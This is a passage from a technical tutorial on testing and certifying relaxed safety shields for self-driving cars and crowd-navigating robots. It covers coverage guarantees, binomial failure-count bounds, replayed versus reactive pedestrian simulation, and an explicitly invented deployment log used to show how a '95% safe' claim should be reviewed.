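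The designer can also limit the total risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues count each action's risk against a risk budget for the run, using probabilities learned from data. These estimates are too low against a rival, because he attacks whenever doing so benefits him. It is safer to count every entry into a state outside the worst-case winning region as an exposure, and to assume that any rival present will exploit it.

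If at most one opponent in 100,000 is such a rival, 1,000 exposures carry a total risk of at most 1%. If one encounter in ten involves an exposure, the car reaches that limit after 10,000 encounters, and the shield then has to return to assuming the worst case. The share of rivals may rise when people learn that they can make these cars crash, so an estimate from before the relaxation could be too low. The calculation also assumes that opponents change from one encounter to the next. A rival who meets the same car every day needs only one exposure to cause a crash, so the shield can't allow any exposures to him.

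## Testing a relaxed shield and judging its safety claim

A developer may claim that a relaxed shield is "safe with probability 95%". To judge the claim, a reviewer needs to know what the 95% is a percentage of, whose behaviour it describes, which version of the agent it applies to, and what happens when the shield cannot certify any action.

### What the 95% refers to

Suppose a car has 200 encounters with pedestrians a day, each lasting 40 time steps, and the 95% is the coverage of its prediction regions. The number of misses then depends on the unit:

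| The 95% applies to | What to expect |
|---|---|
| each time step | 400 missed steps a day |
| each encounter | 10 encounters with a miss a day |
| each day | one day in 20 with any miss |

In the second row, 5% of 200 encounters gives 10 expected misses. If encounters are independent, any daily count from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. The first row doesn't determine how many encounters are affected, since 400 missed steps could fill ten encounters completely or put two misses in each of the 200. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* gives the first row's kind of guarantee, an average over the steps of an endless run.

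A miss doesn't always lead to a collision. The pedestrian may have left her region by walking away from the road, or the car may still have time to stop. If one miss in 50 leads to a collision, ten misses a day would cause an average of one collision every five days. At the 71% failure rate that Hu found when a simulated adversary left the assumed set, the same ten misses would lead to about seven failures a day. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often misses lead to collisions with the kind of people the car will meet. Collisions can also happen without a miss, for instance when the car doesn't follow its plan exactly, and these add to the total.

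The average failure rate in a simulated test depends on which starting states the test includes and how often the tester draws each one. Suppose close encounters make up 1% of the test runs and cause all the failures, and the overall failure rate is 0.1%. Then one close encounter in ten fails. If 20% of real encounters are close, the car fails in 2% of encounters, twenty times the tested rate.

The third question is whether the test result still holds if the agent's policy changes. A new policy can change how people behave, and it changes which allowed actions the agent picks. Hu's test fixes the car's task policy in advance, so the result may not hold for an agent that keeps learning. A tester can partly cover later policies by also running an agent that always proposes the riskiest action the shield allows.

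Finally, the reviewer should ask whether the 95% includes encounters in which the shield had to use an uncertified fallback. If the 95% covers only encounters with a certified action at every step, and these make up 90% of all encounters, the overall guarantee is 85.5%. If the system hands control to a human driver, failures after the handover should also be counted.

### Counting failures in sampled runs

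The most direct test is to run the complete system many times and count the failures. This also catches errors in the solution of the game and in the fallback, which a coverage figure leaves out. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use such a test for safety values that a neural network has learned. They draw $N$ independent starting states from the set that the network considers safe, simulate the system from each, and count the $k$ runs that fail. Let $\varepsilon$ be the failure rate to rule out and $\delta$ the accepted chance of an unlucky sample. If

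$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \;\le\; \delta ,$$

then the true failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with a confidence of at least $1-\delta$. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer if the true rate were exactly $\varepsilon$. When that probability is small, a system with such a high failure rate would rarely have done so well.

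With no failures, the condition reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta$. To bound the failure rate by 0.001 at 95% confidence, the tester needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} = 2{,}994.2,$$

so 2,995 independent runs without a failure. If the tester wants to tolerate one failure, the number rises to about 4,740. At 200 encounters a day, 2,995 encounters take 15 days, and the certified rate still allows a failure every five days. A bound of one in a million takes about three million failure-free runs, which is realistic only in a simulator.

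The tester has to choose the number of runs beforehand. If the tester plans 2,995 runs but extends the test to 4,740 after seeing one failure, the shield gets two chances to pass. A shield with a true failure rate of 0.001 would then pass with a probability of about 7.6% instead of 5%. The runs must also be independent, so 2,995 encounters with the same twenty regular users of a crossing are not enough.

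Lin and Bansal set $\delta$ to $10^{-16}$ in most of their work. A bound of 0.001 then takes about 36,800 failure-free runs, twelve times as many as at 95% confidence. With $\delta$ this small, a designer can test a thousand candidate sets and keep the best one, with a negligible chance that any of the thousand certificates is wrong. At 95% confidence, about 50 of them could be wrong, and picking the best-looking set would favour sets whose certificates are wrong.

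Lin and Bansal's main example is a learned controller that keeps three simulated vehicles apart. An earlier version of the method could certify only a set with no failed runs. Allowing some failures enlarged the certified set by about 45%, but lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%. The permitted failure rate therefore rose from 0.001% to 0.026%, which is 26 times as high. The controller steers all three vehicles, so the example has no opponent, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

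### Certifying only where inference is reliable

Hu applies the same test to the belief-space shield. If too many runs fail, the standard remedy is to require a higher safety value from every starting state, which shrinks the certified set even where the shield works well. Hu instead removes the starting states from which his classifier predicts that the opponent will leave the assumed set. The binomial condition then applies to runs that start in the remaining states, which he calls the trusted inference region.

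He ran both tests with the same required safety value, 20,000 simulated encounters of 10 s each, and a confidence of 99.999%:

| Test | Failed runs | Certified safety level |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 438 | 97.34% |
| Restricted to the trusted inference region | 107 | 99.21% |

Raising the required safety value from 0.1 to 0.7 brought the standard test to only 98.7%. The standard test had to reject far more starting states to certify the same safety level as the restricted test.

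However, the two percentages in the table describe different sets of states. If the classifier rejected 4.67% of starting states here, as it did on Hu's test data, the 438 failures imply that the shield fails in about 36% of the rejected states. The classifier is therefore very good at finding dangerous states, but the car will still encounter them. The 99.21% excludes what happens in those states after the human driver or the more cautious shield takes over. If that substitute failed in 36% of these cases, the whole system would be no safer than it was without the classifier.

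The belief was also wrong in 101 of the 107 remaining failures, so a better classifier or better inference would probably help more than a more accurate value function.

Hu acknowledges that the method needs inference that is accurate most of the time and a reasonable way to predict when it will fail. His guarantee also applies to only one fixed opponent policy, an adversary trained in simulation, and a different adversary could cause more failures. He argues that less aggressive opponents should cause no more failures than the trained one, which is plausible for ordinary pedestrians but isn't part of the theorem. The failure count accounts for the trained adversary's reactions to the shield, because both act in every run, but real people may react differently.

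For drives longer than 10 s, Hu suggests repeating the classifier's check along the way. The later states result from the car's own driving, so their distribution may differ from the one the tester sampled. The chance of failure also adds up over successive periods.

### Recorded, simulated and live pedestrians

Many tests replay other road users' recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for self-driving software, does this because the paths are realistic and the results are reproducible. The paper acknowledges the drawback that these road users don't react to the car, but warns that reactive models can be unstable or unrealistic.

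The choice can completely change a safety result. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, tested five robot planners on 500 episodes based on the ETH-UCY recordings of pedestrians. In one version, people followed their recorded paths. In the other, they had the same starting points and destinations but used the collision-avoidance algorithm ORCA to avoid the robot and each other. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision:

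| Planner | Replayed pedestrians | Reacting pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd (joins groups walking its way) | 12% | 0% |
| Model predictive control | 9% | 0% |
| CrowdAttn (learned) | 44% | 0% |
| ORCA | 26% | 0% |
| SARL (learned) | 71% | 0% |

Simulated pedestrians that reacted to the robot avoided it so well that a planner with a 71% collision rate looked as safe as one with a 9% rate. A good safety result in such a simulator is weak evidence that a relaxed shield is safe, because the simulated people may be making up for the shield's errors.

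Replay can be too harsh, because many real people would have stepped aside. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found the same for traffic. When a car departed from its recorded path, replayed vehicles often collided with it, while vehicles controlled by learned reactive models did so much less often. Replay can also be too lenient, since it leaves out the pedestrian who hurries across because the car isn't slowing down, and anyone who walks up to a robot out of curiosity. *PeRoI* (2025) is a dataset of 18,669 pedestrian paths recorded near robots. About 16% of the paths involve an interaction, and the dataset has a separate label for people who were attracted to the robot. A simulator in which everyone avoids the robot can't produce this attraction.

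A simulator that reproduces recordings closely may not react realistically. In *ReactSim-Bench*, some models matched recorded traffic better than others but did worse when the tested car behaved differently from the recording. Models that learn by imitating recordings are trained on few examples of how people respond to such departures. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that the simulated reactions are realistic, such as a comparison with live encounters.

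*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of replay. A robot policy trained on replayed pedestrians stayed robust when the test pedestrians reacted, and it also did best in a real-robot experiment. This is a good reason to train on replayed paths, but it doesn't establish that a collision rate measured on them is accurate.

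Some even more limited driving benchmarks only score short plans against a recording, without letting the car carry them out. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that small deviations that hardly matter over 4 s can grow into failures on routes of several minutes. Such scores would also make an overly strict shield look better than it is, because a car that keeps away from everyone scores well even though it can get stuck in traffic.

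Live trials capture real reactions to the robot, but usually include too few runs to show that collisions are rare. Zhu and colleagues sent their robot across a crowded museum 20 times without a collision. The robot could move on its own only while a supervisor held a touch-sensitive handle. By the binomial condition, 20 collision-free runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence). If the true rate were the 12% measured on replayed paths, 20 collision-free runs would still occur about 8% of the time.

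The three kinds of test are useful for different problems:

| Test | Drift | Reaction | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pedestrians | Yes, with recordings from later dates or new places | No | No |
| Reactive simulation | Only changes the designer has included | Only as realistic as the simulated people | Yes, by training an adversary against the shield |
| Live trials | Yes, if they last long enough | Yes | Rarely, unless testers try to cause a failure |

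Combining them makes sense. *Following Is All You Need* (2025), another study of robots in crowds, uses replay in its simulations and studies reactions in live experiments. *SidewalkBench* (2026) adds scripted pedestrians who cross the robot's path, overtake it or signal it to stop. Scripts help find specific faults, but they can't give a failure probability for the street because the designer decides how often each event happens.

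### Signs of failure and how to measure them

Testing has to continue after deployment, because people's behaviour and the car's policy can both change. A log of forecasts, true positions, radii and certified actions is enough to check for five signs of failure:

| Sign | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Some groups have much lower coverage | Share of encounters with a miss, by age, time of day and distance |
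| Misses come together | Longest run of consecutive missed steps, in seconds |
| The radius grows | Median radius per week, and share of steps at the worst-case radius |
| The shield often has no certified action | Share of steps and share of encounters with an uncertified fallback |
| A policy update changes behaviour | Coverage and forecast errors before and after each update |

The radius needs its own check because an adaptive shield can keep its coverage on target by enlarging the region until the shield is hardly relaxed any more. Uncertified fallbacks also need a separate check because coverage doesn't include them, so a shield could have perfect coverage and still have no safe action in a third of encounters.

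### An invented test log

Suppose a developer claims that pedestrians stay inside their prediction regions in 95% of encounters and that the car is therefore safe in 95% of them. The log covers 600 encounters, each with 40 steps of 0.1 s. Halfway through the log, an update allowed the car to keep its speed more often. The shield adjusts its radius as forecast errors come in.

| | Before the update | After the update |
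|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 300 | 300 |
| Encounters with a miss | 9 | 21 |
| Encounters with children / with a miss | 30 / 4 | 30 / 8 |
| Missed steps | 18 | 105 |
| Longest run of misses | 0.3 s | 1.4 s |
| Median radius 2 s ahead | 0.9 m | 1.3 m |
| Encounters with an uncertified fallback | 6 | 40 |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |

Each of the five checks reveals a problem, although the totals seem to support the claim. Misses occurred in 30 of 600 encounters, or exactly 5%, and in only 0.5% of steps.

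**Subgroups.** The region missed 12 of 60 children, or 20%, compared with 3.3% of adults. If the true rate for children were 5%, this many misses or more would occur less than once in 10,000 logs.

The longest run of consecutive misses grew from 0.3 s to 1.4 s. The pedestrian at the kerb needs 1.25 s to reach the car's path, so she could get there while still outside the region.

The median radius rose by 0.4 m, which means the forecasts got worse. The larger radius undoes part of the shield's relaxation, but the shield still misses more often than before.

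**Fallback.** The share of encounters with an uncertified fallback rose from 2% to 13% after the update. Including encounters with a miss, at most 15 encounters (5%) were potentially unsafe before the update and at most 61 (20%) after it. The log therefore supports a safety level of only about 80% for the current version, even before allowing for chance.

**Policy update.** Misses rose from 9 to 21. If the miss rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the increase is probably real. Both halves had the same number of children, so that can't explain the increase. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the update caused it.

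The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the current version is safe, because only the 300 encounters after the update involve that version. Zero collisions in 300 encounters is compatible with a collision rate of up to 1%, or about two collisions a day at 200 encounters a day.

The reviewer should reject the claim for the current version. The old version may well meet the 5% limit, but the log isn't enough to establish that. At 95% confidence, 300 encounters support a 5% limit only if at most 8 were potentially unsafe, and the old version had at least 9. The developer should go back to the old version, calibrate a separate radius for children, and collect more encounters before repeating the claim.
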